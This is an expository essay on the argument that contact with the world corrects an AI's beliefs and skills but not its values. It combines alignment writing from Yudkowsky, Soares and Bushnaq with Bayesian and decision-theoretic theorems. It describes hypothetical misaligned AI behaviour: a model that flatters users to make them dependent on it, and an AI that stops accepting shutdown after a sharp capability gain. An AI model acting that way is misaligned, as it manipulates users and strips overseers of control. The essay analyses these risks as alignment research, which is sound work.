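# The Argument That Reality Corrects an AI's Beliefs and Skills but Not Its Values

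## The claim that the world corrects beliefs but not values

AI alignment research asks how to make AI systems aim at what their developers or users want. One of its central arguments distinguishes between the capabilities and the values that a system acquires in training. A system's capabilities are what it can do, such as predict, reason, plan and act to bring about outcomes. Its values are what its choices aim at. Proponents of the argument hold that contact with the world corrects mistakes in the capabilities of almost any learner, but that no comparable process corrects mistakes in its values. If they are right, then as systems grow more capable and meet situations that nobody prepared them for, their values are more likely to differ from the intended ones than their capabilities are to fail.

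### A wrong logarithm and an unwanted desire

Lucius Bushnaq illustrated the difference with two thought experiments in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post of 19 August 2026. He wrote it at the AI company Goodfire and works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

In one example, a fluke in the training data has left almost every logarithm problem with an answer that begins with 2. The model has learned a sound general method for logarithms, because it still had to get the other digits right, but it has also learned a strong habit of putting a 2 at the front. Now it has to write a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. Suppose one step needs the natural logarithm of 50, which is about 3.91, and the model writes 2.91. Running the calculation backwards gives about 18 instead of 50, other quantities in the program disagree with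 the figure, and the simulated bridge moves in ways a real bridge could not. A model that is trying to make the program work has every reason to trace the fault, and a fairly able one will find it, distrust its habit and redo the calculation without a trainer having to notice the error.

The other model went through training meant to make it nice. The people who rated its answers sometimes gave better marks to flattery, so it learned something close to niceness but not the same. It values doing things that seem nice, and it also values making people psychologically dependent on it when it can. Suppose it later reviews its own conduct and notices the second desire. The desire doesn't crash any program, and users may well come back more often than before. Whether the model does anything about it depends on what else it wants. It might drop the flattery. Bushnaq writes that it might also decide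 it dislikes being nice, or blend the two into a new trait that plays out quite differently from either. In each case, it corrects itself by the standard of its present goals, which reflect the trainers' intentions only if training put them there.

One reply is that the model might want to have the values its trainers intended. Bushnaq grants that this desire would help, but answers that trainers would first have to instil it cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's decisions. That is a fair answer, though trainers would then have only one value to get right instead of all of them.

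### How a model comes by its errors

A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures error on the training task. A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word). The usual loss on each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is therefore highest when the model confidently predicts a wrong word. It is about 0.69 if the model gave the right word a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred.

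Gradient descent is the method of adjustment. At each step a computer works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It then moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of those slopes and η for the size of the step. Enough repetitions over enough text produce a model that knows a great deal, since knowing things is a good way to predict text. According to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), internet text in vast quantities is where today's AI agents get both their knowledge and their expectations.

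Developers then continue training with other kinds of feedback, meaning any signal that depends on what the system did and changes what it does next. Some feedback comes from tasks with a ground truth, a correct answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs. Other feedback comes from people. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model (a reward model) to predict the raters' judgements, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. These ratings are an imperfect signal of what people want, as the dependence case already suggests. Both kinds of feedback are based on the model's outputs, and no step in training writes a belief or value directly into the model.

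Generalization is how learned behaviour carries over to situations a model never saw in training. Distribution shift is the change between the situations a system trained on and those it now meets. The habit of beginning with 2 lowered the loss during training because the fluke held there, but it became an error when the problems changed.

### Three statements of the argument

The best-known wording of the argument is item 21 of *AGI Ruin*, a list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, published the list in June 2022. It gives reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's, will kill everyone.

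Yudkowsky argues that questions such as what the environment is really like, and which actions would change it in which ways, have something like a single answer, or a single bucket of answers, and that a simple training process pushes learners into that bucket. A learner with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and "reality hits back". A learner with a faulty way of revising its beliefs also predicts badly, so gradient descent repairs the way of revising along with the belief. By contrast, he sees unbounded degrees of freedom in the choice of a utility function (a rule that ranks outcomes by how much an agent prefers them). He also sees many "reflectively coherent fixpoints", which are sets of values that their holder would keep after judging them by those same values. For example, someone who cares only about chess will find no reason to stop, however long he reflects, as long as he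 judges by that value alone. Yudkowsky concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far".

Yudkowsky's complaint in item 21 is about values that fit the loss on the cases training happens to cover but go wrong on a wider range. He does not say that training has no effect on values. Two models that give the same output on every training example have the same loss, so the loss cannot be used to select the one with better values. The same is true of beliefs, since a model with the habit of writing 2 and a model without it may also match on every training example. The asymmetry therefore has to come from what happens after training. A wrong belief produces failures as soon as conditions change, and those failures matter to the system whatever it wants, but a wrong value may produce nothing that the system itself would count as a failure.

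In two other items on the list, Yudkowsky explains why he expects conditions to change so much. Developers cannot let a system attempt a catastrophe and then train it not to, so whatever alignment it acquires in safe conditions must carry over to dangerous ones. Growing more intelligent is also itself a distribution shift, because it gives the system options it never had to consider when it was weaker.

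The image of an attractor comes from *A central AI alignment problem*, a post of 15 June 2022 by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points and return to after small disturbances, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Soares argues that good capabilities are an attractor because many training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. But this attractor has "a free parameter", which is what the system is optimizing for, and he argues that no similarly strong attractor draws that parameter towards what the developers would prefer.

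Soares illustrates this with an invented laboratory whose staff train an AI in many video games and simulated worlds. They teach it to let certain characters remove it from a game, so that it will accept being shut down. They also train it out of a kind of wishful thinking, in which it convinces itself that bad situations are unlikely. Training goes well, but then the system's abilities leap far beyond what it was trained on. Soares predicts that it will still avoid wishful thinking but will no longer accept being shut down. He calls the leap a "sharp left turn". The *Sharp Left Turn* entry on LessWrong, the forum where he posted the essay, defines the term as capabilities generalizing across many domains while alignment properties that held earlier fail to generalize.

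Soares's claim is stronger than Yudkowsky's item 21. A system that gets better at pursuing almost any goal will see that being switched off would interfere with that goal, so on Soares's view growing skill works against the training to accept shutdown. One can accept that the world doesn't correct values without accepting that growing skill undermines them. Soares says he is summarizing his view of the left turn more than arguing for it, and he makes it hard to test in advance. He counts an AI's good answers to moral questions as little evidence either way, and concedes that, inconveniently, sceptics are therefore liable to stay sceptical until it is too late. He says his view could change if he had a technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed certain capability thresholds, which he does not specify, without such a turn.

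Bushnaq claims no originality for his 2026 version, but he adds an account of why sloppy training still yields capable models. He argues that skill lowers very many kinds of loss, so training can improve it even when badly aimed. If developers mean to have a model memorize weather data and accidentally feed it the Spanish Wikipedia, the model will be worse at weather than they hoped, but it will still have learned something. Even a model that deceives its supervisor may become cleverer by doing so. Physics and logic are "an omnipresent supervisor" for skill, whereas people have to design any signal towards alignment with care. Alignment is also a narrower target, because its definition refers to human values in particular.

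The three writers attribute the correction of beliefs to different things. Yudkowsky attributes it to gradient descent, which normally stops when training ends. Soares's version depends on the variety of tasks. In Bushnaq's logarithm example, the model corrects itself in use, by its own reasoning, with no change to its parameters. This correction could continue for as long as the system runs, but it may fix only the answer. Without notes or further training, the model may write 2.91 again the next day and have to correct it again.

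All three illustrate the argument with human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes. Their descendants developed skills that reached far beyond the ancestral environment, such as walking on the Moon, but they also use contraceptives and have little wish to bring their desires back into line with reproduction. This is a single case, and a commenter under Soares's post objected that unless someone works out how AI training resembles and differs from evolution, the comparison cannot separate the alignment proposals that would fail from those that exploit a difference.

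### The argument as numbered premises

Put together, the statements come to this:

1. Questions about what the world is like, and about which actions would bring about which results, have roughly one best set of answers.
2. Almost any learner in contact with the world meets steady pressure towards those answers, whatever it aims at.
3. Many different sets of values are coherent, so a highly capable system could hold any one of them and, on reflection, keep it.
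4. Nothing presses a system towards the values its developers meant it to have with the strength and constancy of the pressure in premise 2.
5. Therefore, when a system moves beyond the situations it trained on, its skill carries over further than its alignment.

Premise 1 can hold even if capable systems disagree about some things and none of them reaches the best answers. Soares remarks that humans are far from ideal reasoners and still do impressive things, so a system could be formidable without being close to ideal. The section on prediction errors covers the theory behind the premise, and the section on separately trained models covers whether existing networks provide evidence for it.

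Premise 2 depends heavily on the words "steady" and "whatever it aims at". The bad logarithm was discovered because a program depended on it. Bushnaq himself adds that the flaws must not be so large that the model can't think clearly enough to see what is going wrong. The section on failed plans discusses whether the same skills serve every goal, and the next section discusses subjects where feedback on skill is rare, late or impossible to check.

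Premise 3 is close to what philosophers of AI call the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky takes the thesis for granted and tells readers who doubt it to find another introduction. Even if the thesis is true, it concerns which values are possible, not which are likely in a model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The argument needs the unwanted values to be likely enough to worry about. One section covers why evidence about the world leaves values undetermined, and another covers whether reason, cooperation or empowerment might make values converge.

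Premise 4 is a comparison, but much careless discussion of the argument drops the comparison and claims that nothing corrects an AI's values at all. Developers do correct them throughout training, with ratings and other feedback. The unresolved questions are how strong and accurate that correction is, and whether anything continues it after deployment. The sections on training feedback, human oversight, and law and markets examine these possible sources of correction in turn.

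The conclusion also requires the AI's values to contain an error to begin with, which the premises do not establish. If training got the values exactly right, the lack of later correction would do no harm unless something else disturbed them. Bushnaq argues that training will not get them exactly right, partly because trainers would often fail to recognize aligned behaviour and would reward something else. He expects that a small mismatch tends to stay, while Soares expects the match to break. A small mismatch that persists might be tolerable in an assistant that people watch closely, but much less so in a system that acts on a large scale without them.

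Other researchers reject the conclusion and think values are easier to learn than skills, so alignment would generalize further than capabilities. Steven Byrnes describes both positions in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision the AI would have.

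## How prediction errors push different learners towards the same beliefs

The argument's first premise is that questions about the world have roughly one best set of answers. For questions about what a learner will observe next, this follows from how training measures error, as the example of a biased coin shows.

### The best forecast for a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Before each toss a learner announces a probability of heads, q, and then pays the same kind of loss as a language model in training: −ln q if the coin lands heads and −ln(1 − q) if it lands tails. Over many tosses the average cost is

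L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.

| Forecast of heads | Average loss per toss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.643 | 1.033 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.778 |

Over 1,000 tosses, the gap between 0.693 and 0.611 nats per toss adds up to about 82 nats. The learner who forecast 70% therefore gave the actual sequence a probability more than 10³⁵ times higher than the learner who kept forecasting 50% did.

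For a coin with any true probability p, the average loss splits into two parts:

L(q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

H is the entropy of the coin. Even a forecaster who knows the bias has an average loss of H, because single tosses remain unpredictable. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra average loss from forecasting q when the truth is p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. The proof uses the fact that ln x never exceeds x − 1, and equals it only at x = 1. Applying this to the ratios q/p and (1 − q)/(1 − p) shows that −D is at most (q − p) + (p − q), which is zero.

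The true probability is therefore the only forecast with the lowest loss, and gradient descent moves forecasts towards it from either side. At a forecast of 50%, the slope of the loss is −0.8, so gradient descent raises the forecast. At 90%, the slope is about +2.2, so gradient descent lowers it. The forecaster's goals don't enter the calculation. A later section covers what the same tosses could teach a learner about its goals.

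The result depends on how mistakes are penalized. If the learner were penalized only for calling a toss wrongly, forecasts of 51% and 99% heads would receive the same penalty, since both would lead it to call heads and be wrong 30% of the time. Log loss penalizes the two forecasts differently.

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) likewise split a sequence predictor's training loss into the entropy of the source and the model's divergence from it. For a language model, the source is whatever process produced the training text, so the best forecast is accurate about the text but not necessarily about the world. If three writers in ten repeat a mistake, the loss is lowest when the model gives that mistake a 30% probability. The model may well also need to know the right answer to predict the other seven writers.

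### Learners who start far apart

So far the learner has started with no knowledge and adjusted a single number. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the coin's possible biases. After each toss, it multiplies the weight of each bias by the probability that bias gave to the outcome. With a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, a convenient choice, the learner behaves as if it had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. After *k* heads in *n* real tosses, its forecast probability of heads on the next toss is (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

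Suppose two learners forecast the chance that a coin lands heads. A sceptic with the prior Beta(1, 9) starts at 10%, and an optimist with the prior Beta(9, 1) starts at 90%. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, their forecasts are 40% and 80%. After 70 heads in 100 they are 64.5% and 71.8%, and after 700 in 1,000 they are 69.4% and 70.2%. After n tosses, the gap between them is 8/(n + 10), however the coin lands.

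The learners' forecasts for the next toss converge well before their beliefs about the whole future do. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* finds the same for a similar pair of learners. After 1,000 tosses, the sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts for the next toss differ by less than one percentage point, but the sceptic gives a probability of about 39% that the long-run share of heads exceeds 69.8%, while the optimist gives about 61%.

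David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general result in 1962. Two learners, P and Q, watch the same endless stream of observations, which need not be coin tosses. Suppose any event to which P gives probability zero also has probability zero for Q, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with probability one according to Q, the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any future event shrinks to zero. If the condition also holds with P and Q swapped, both can be sure in advance that they will come to agree. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, wrote that "rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

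The proof uses the ratio of Q's probability for everything seen so far to P's. Each observation multiplies this ratio by Q's probability for that observation divided by P's. Under the condition, the ratio settles at a finite number above zero. This can happen only if the multipliers approach one, so the two learners must come to give nearly equal probabilities to whatever happens next. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the optimist has given the sequence about 820 times the probability that the sceptic gave it. If the share of heads stays at 70%, the ratio levels off near 880 as their predictions for the next toss converge.

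Q can be another learner or the real process that generates the data. In the second case the theorem guarantees accuracy as well as agreement, but our two learners don't meet its condition. They spread their belief smoothly over all biases, so each gives probability zero to a long-run share of exactly 70%, which is what will in fact happen. QuantEcon notes that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem therefore doesn't cover a coin of fixed bias, and uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem instead to show that the learners merge with each other. Their forecasts for the next toss still approach 70%, though their beliefs about the infinite future never fully merge with the truth. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that the theorem's condition is essentially necessary for merging.

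### Solomonoff's limit on total error

A learner facing the real world doesn't know in advance that it is watching a coin. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that assumes almost nothing about the source of its data. It considers every process that a computer program could generate and gives each one a starting weight of roughly 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so each additional bit halves the weight. Its prediction is the weighted average of all these processes' predictions, and it updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

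The guarantee holds because the average includes the true process with some weight w, so the probability it gives to any sequence is at least w times the true probability. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total loss never exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the truth from the beginning by more than ln(1/w), however long the sequence. With w = 2⁻ᴷ, that limit is K ln 2 nats. If a 1,000-bit program describes the true process, the limit is about 693 nats, plus a constant that depends on the choice of programming language. Our learner who always forecasts 50% for the 70% coin passes 693 nats of extra loss after about 8,400 tosses, and its extra loss keeps growing.

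Solomonoff's own theorem, from 1978, is about squared errors. Writing M for his predictor's probability of the next observation and μ for the true one, it is

Σ E[(M − μ)²] < K(μ) ln 2 + constant

where the sum runs over all future steps and all possible observations, and E is the average over what the true process might produce. A sum of infinitely many positive terms can stay finite only if the terms dwindle, so the errors must eventually become small. Two such predictors that use different programming languages give the same hypotheses different weights, yet both approach the true process and therefore each other. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, who present the theory for readers without much mathematics, stress how weak the assumption is: only that some computable process generates the data. They also give a slower version for learners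 such as the sceptic and the optimist, whose priors are smooth. For them the total error has no fixed ceiling, but it grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations.

As an ideal, this comes close to what Yudkowsky needs when he writes in the MIRI list of a single bucket of answers. But no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it requires a sum over all programs, and no general method can tell which of them will produce a given output. Solomonoff argued that this "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction" (*Abstracts of Selected Publications*). He may be right about its usefulness, but the bound is a theorem about the exact predictor and may not hold for approximations.

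### Limited computing power and unfamiliar conditions

Li and Teng worked out how much of the guarantee remains when a predictor only comes close to the ideal one. Let η be its excess loss in bits, averaged over all the sources it might meet, and let w be the weight of one particular source in that average. Up to a constant factor, its total squared error on that source can be as large as

log(1/w) + η/w

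The first term is the loss that even the ideal predictor incurs. The second can be very large. Suppose η is 0.01 bits and a particular opening of a sequence has a probability of one in a million. A predictor could match the ideal everywhere except after that opening, where it outputs 50–50 for the next 10,000 binary symbols. This adds at most one bit of loss per symbol, so the average loss rises by at most 10,000 bits divided by a million, or 0.01 bits. On a source that always begins this way, a predictor with a nearly ideal average loss would make 10,000 useless forecasts in a row.

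Li and Teng built this case for a proof, so it isn't evidence that trained networks fail this way. They do think the contrast helps explain why models with strong benchmark results can perform badly in rare situations. The extra error is only about as large as η when averaged over sources in their training proportions.

The model's predictions can get worse when the proportions change. Li and Teng also show that if no kind of source is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the average extra error stays within roughly log C + Cη. A situation that becomes a thousand times more common can therefore magnify the model's existing flaws a thousandfold, and no such limit applies to a situation that never occurred in training. They conclude that developers should add data, synthetic if necessary, on important but rare tasks.

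Yudkowsky argues that gradient descent corrects wrong beliefs, but it does so only in proportion to how often those beliefs cause prediction errors on the training data, which weakens this part of his case. Wrong beliefs about rare or new conditions have to be corrected later, when the learner encounters those conditions, and only a learner that can still revise its beliefs will benefit.

### Learners whose priors exclude the truth

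Some learners can't revise the relevant belief, however much they observe. QuantEcon gives an example in which one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time. Bayes' rule only moves probability between hypotheses that already have some, so the two agents always stay 45 percentage points apart.

More data can even make a learner more confident in a false belief. Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities for our 70% coin, that it lands heads 50% of the time or 80% of the time. The 80% forecast diverges less from the truth, by 0.028 nats a toss against 0.082, so the odds shift towards it as tosses accumulate. After 1,000 tosses, the odds are typically about e⁵⁴ to 1 in favour of 80%.

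The sceptic and the optimist also rule out the possibility that the coin changes. If someone swaps it after the first 1,000 tosses for a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, and the next 1,000 tosses bring 300 heads, their forecasts become 49.8% and 50.2%, which agree almost perfectly but are both wrong by about 20 points. The sceptic needs about 7,000 tosses of the new coin to get down to 35%. A learner that allowed for a swap would notice far sooner, so the remedy is a wider set of hypotheses, such as the one Solomonoff's predictor has. Even a wide set is not always enough. QuantEcon cites a 1986 result by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, who found models with infinitely many adjustable quantities in which a Bayesian's beliefs can fail to approach the truth, even though the prior had not ruled out the truth.

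Researchers have tested whether real language models learn about coins in this way. In theory, a model that reached the lowest possible loss on data from many sources would behave like a Bayesian average over them, and would revise its forecasts as examples appeared in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found something close to that. The models started with skewed ideas about coins and tended to ignore explicit statements of the bias, but once they saw tosses, their forecasts moved consistently with Bayes' rule. Most of the remaining error came from the starting point. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 tosses of coins with a true bias of 25%, 50% or 75% and compared them with a Bayesian who began with no preference. The models usually moved in the right direction, and larger ones did so more clearly. However, smaller models'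 forecasts often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models frequently became too confident and drifted towards 0% or 100%. These results count against the expectation that beliefs improve smoothly with capability, though 100 tosses in a prompt provide far less correction than a working life in the world.

### Agreement on forecasts without agreement on explanations

All these theorems concern what learners expect to observe. Learners can agree on that and still disagree about why.

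Suppose the learners never see the coin and only hear a reporter call out the results, and 70% of the calls are heads. One learner believes that the reporter is accurate and the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Another believes that the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the reporter gets a quarter of the calls wrong, at random. On the second view, a call of heads has probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, which is also 0.70. Both learners average a log loss of 0.611 nats per call, and since every call has the same probability under either theory, no number of calls will change the relative odds of the two theories. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by data.

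In the reporter's case, the two learners disagree about how the evidence relates to the coin. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) describes earlier work in which even vanishingly small uncertainty about how likely each hypothesis made the evidence left Bayesian learners substantially apart in the long run. Pomatto and colleagues allow a broader kind of probability than usual, under which two opinions can agree on every finite history but differ about infinite ones. The data then support both opinions equally at every stage, so the opinions never merge.

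Scientists usually settle such ties by preferring the simpler theory. Rathmanner and Hutter use the example of ancient astronomers, who kept the Earth at the centre by adding epicycles (circles upon circles) until their model fitted the observed planets, and of Copernicus, whose 1543 model was more elegant, though it kept some epicycles. Solomonoff's weights also favour the theory with the shorter program, but that preference is part of the prior. If two theories give the same probability to every possible observation, a learner's odds between them never change from those in its prior, and two learners with different programming languages may start with different odds.

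A learner can predict well without choosing an explanation, since, as Rathmanner and Hutter point out, the Bayesian average can forecast well without ever identifying the true process. They also describe two ways of building the universal predictor. One averages over processes that involve chance, and the other averages over deterministic programs, with uncertainty about which program is running. The two predictors agree up to a constant factor, so a learner who thinks a coin is governed by chance and a learner who thinks every toss was settled long ago can make practically the same forecasts. Neural networks with matching forecasts may also encode the world differently inside, and researchers have to examine trained models to find out whether they do.

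Learners who share an explanation will make the same forecasts from it, but learners who make the same forecasts may not share an explanation. The difference matters when conditions change. If the reporter leaves and the learners watch the coin directly, one forecasts 70% heads and the other 90%. If the true figure is 70%, the mistaken learner's expected loss is 0.154 nats a toss higher, and a bystander who had given the two theories equal odds would typically favour the right one by about 100 to 1 after 30 tosses. Prediction errors can therefore correct a false explanation once the learner meets a situation where it affects the forecast, provided the learner survives its mistakes, which is easy when predicting a coin but may not be when predicting whether a bridge will hold. A false explanation that never affects a forecast does no harm to the learner's predictions. Yudkowsky's "bucket"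 is the better of his two phrases for this, because a bucket can hold several theories that no observation has yet told apart.

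## How failed plans teach the same skills whatever the goal

A capable system can also discover its mistakes by acting, because its plans tend to fail when it has misunderstood something. But agents have different goals, so it isn't obvious that failure would teach them all the same things. Soares assumes that it mostly would when he argues that very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think. Part of the support for this comes from a theorem about the value of facts to anyone making a choice.

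### What a fact is worth to people who want opposite things

Suppose a game-show host has put a car behind one of two doors and a goat behind the other. Ann wants the car, and Bob, who keeps goats, wants the goat. They play on separate evenings, and each keeps what is behind the one door they open. Both think the car is 60% likely to be on the left, so Ann opens the left door, Bob opens the right one, and each has a 60% chance of getting the prize they want. If a stagehand tells them where the car is, each is certain to get that prize. The same fact raises both their chances by 40 percentage points, even though they want opposite things.

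A less reliable stagehand can still help. If he is right 80% of the time, following his tip gives each of them an 80% chance. If he is right only 55% of the time, his tip can't outweigh what they already think. Even after he names the right-hand door, the car is still 55% likely to be on the left, so they ignore him and are no worse off.

The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967. Let P(s) be the probability an agent gives to the world being in state s, and let u(a, s) be the value it places on the result of act a in that state. If it has to choose now, the best it can expect is

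max over a of Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

Now suppose it could first make an observation with possible results e₁, e₂ and so on. Write V(a, e) for the expected value of act a once the agent has seen result e and updated by Bayes' rule. Since P(s) is the average of the updated probabilities, the value of choosing now is the same as

max over a of Σₖ P(eₖ) V(a, eₖ)

and the value of looking first is

Σₖ P(eₖ) × [max over a of V(a, eₖ)]

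An agent that chooses before looking must take the same act whatever the result. An agent that looks first can take the best act for each result, so it expects to do at least as well, and better unless one act would be best whatever it saw. The proof holds for any u, so it covers Ann, Bob and an agent with any other preference between the prizes.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to agents whose evidence is uncertain.

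The equal gains in the example come from its symmetry. Someone who would be equally happy with a car or a goat gains nothing from the stagehand. Good proved that free information never worsens the expected outcome for any goal of this kind, but which facts are worth having still depends on the goal.

### Where free information can hurt

Information is rarely free. If getting the prize is worth 1 to Ann, she should refuse to pay more than 0.4 for the stagehand's secret. Wheeler describes the usual Bayesian defence of Good's result, which is that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning that the agent only has to weigh against the benefit. For an AI system, the cost might be computing time or a chance to act missed while it investigates.

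A harder exception arises when other people react to an agent's investigations. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a short critique, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions. Good used the same probabilities for the world whether or not the agent looks. Suppose that when the host catches a player peeking, he tosses a coin to decide where the prizes go before the player can choose. Peeking then lowers Ann's chance from 60% to 50%. Competitors, opponents and supervisors can all react similarly.

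The proof also assumes that the agent cares about what happens and doesn't separately care what it believes. Someone who enjoys suspense may reasonably refuse to hear how a film ends. An agent that most wants to stay sure of something will avoid any test that might make it doubt. Soares's imaginary laboratory had to train an AI out of a habit like this, and an agent that valued the habit for its own sake would have no reason to give it up. The argument's second premise, that the world corrects a learner whatever its goals, therefore needs an exception for some goals about the learner's own state of mind.

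Good's result is about what the agent itself expects. If Ann thinks a stagehand's tips are right 80% of the time but he is lying 80% of the time, she will follow them and win one evening in five.

### Competence at many goals requires a model of the world

Good showed that agents have a reason to collect facts, but an agent might still manage without many of them by reacting well to whatever is in front of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent can't do this if it is good at enough tasks that take several steps. Such an agent must have a world model, which is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another.

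The theorem assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. In each state it chooses, without randomness, among at least two actions. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that never changes. A goal can be to reach some state immediately, at the next step or eventually, and goals can combine into sequences and alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to carry out a fixed series of repairs or else find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

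The agent also has to be competent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. Richens and colleagues show that its choices then reveal an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

In the proof, an agent faces a series of bets. Suppose turning a key opens a stiff lock 70% of the time, and a robot's goal is to get either at most r openings in 100 tries or more than r. Its first move commits it to one of the two. When r is small, "more than r" is the better bet. A perfect robot switches to "at most r" when r reaches 70, so an observer who raises r one step at a time can estimate the lock's reliability from where the robot switches. A less than perfect robot may switch somewhat early or late, which is why the estimate has an error.

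For this lock and an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.22 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate at depth 1,001 must estimate the probability to within about 0.065. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an accident with a one-in-a-thousand probability, the error at depth 101 can be nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the 90% standard and still badly misjudge unlikely disasters.

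Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, so none met the theorem's condition. The method's estimates were still good on average, and their error shrank with depth at about the rate in the theorem. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes another way to recover a model of the world, using an agent's internal estimates of how well each action would serve each goal. It also presents evidence that better agents have more accurate models.

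### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about immediate results. Such an agent can choose the action that leads to the best next state without knowing the probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices contain no information about them. They also note that, for agents the theorem does cover, it shows only that their choices contain the information. Those agents may not use the information to plan, or "know" it in any richer sense. Agents that are equally good at these goals may even disagree about which of two features of a situation causes the other.

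*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they can't fully see. Oddly, a good enough agent must contain a model of how the states change even if they all look the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. After its first move, it does best by wandering at random, and it only has to judge which alternative is more likely to come about. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without a model of the hidden world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also undo the result.

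For the argument about values, I think the bigger gap is that the theorem concerns one agent that can take on many goals, while Soares's argument requires many agents with different goals to learn the same things. The theorem applies to his case only if pursuing one large goal involves pursuing many smaller ones. That is plausible for an agent with wide ambitions, since almost any large project needs money, tools, cooperation and a working knowledge of physics, but much less plausible for a program that only plays chess. (The section on law and markets discusses whether competition also selects for systems that seek such resources.)

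Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, give a more realistic picture of what agents would share. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and current state can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit short of 100% at every depth. They therefore look for guarantees about particular transitions. An online shopping task, for instance, may depend on logging in, choosing the right version of a product and submitting the order. An agent can succeed while being completely wrong about parts of the world that its plan doesn't involve. Their procedure for certifying a transition compares the agent's choices with the transition's true probability, so testers can use it only where they already know that probability. If the paper is right, two agents with different aims should agree about the steps that both their plans depend on, but may disagree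 about much else.

### Finding the fault without a trainer

Plans still fail after training ends, and a capable agent can learn from these failures without a trainer, as the model with the wrong logarithm did in the first section. The agent first has to notice that something went wrong, which is hard when results come late or never, as the next section discusses. It then has to find the cause. Suppose a plan has ten independent steps that each work 90% of the time. The whole plan succeeds only 35% of the time, and after a failure each step has just a 15% chance of having gone wrong, so the agent learns very little about what to fix from the final result alone. Checking after every step lets it find the error immediately.

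*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports tests of robots that choose actions by predicting what would follow. Models trained to predict five steps ahead ranked actions reliably only for targets five to ten control steps away, while the actual goals lay 16 to 53 steps away. For distant goals, robots that planned entirely from predictions succeeded 23% of the time. Letting them replan as they saw what had actually happened raised this to 30%, but giving them intermediate goals from an expert, close enough for the model to handle, raised it to 76%.

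The agent also needs another attempt and somewhere to store the fix. Notes help only if the agent drew the right lesson and later reads them. A model that concluded from one wrong logarithm that all its arithmetic is unreliable would be safer than before but slower. One that succeeded after changing something irrelevant might record that change as the fix.

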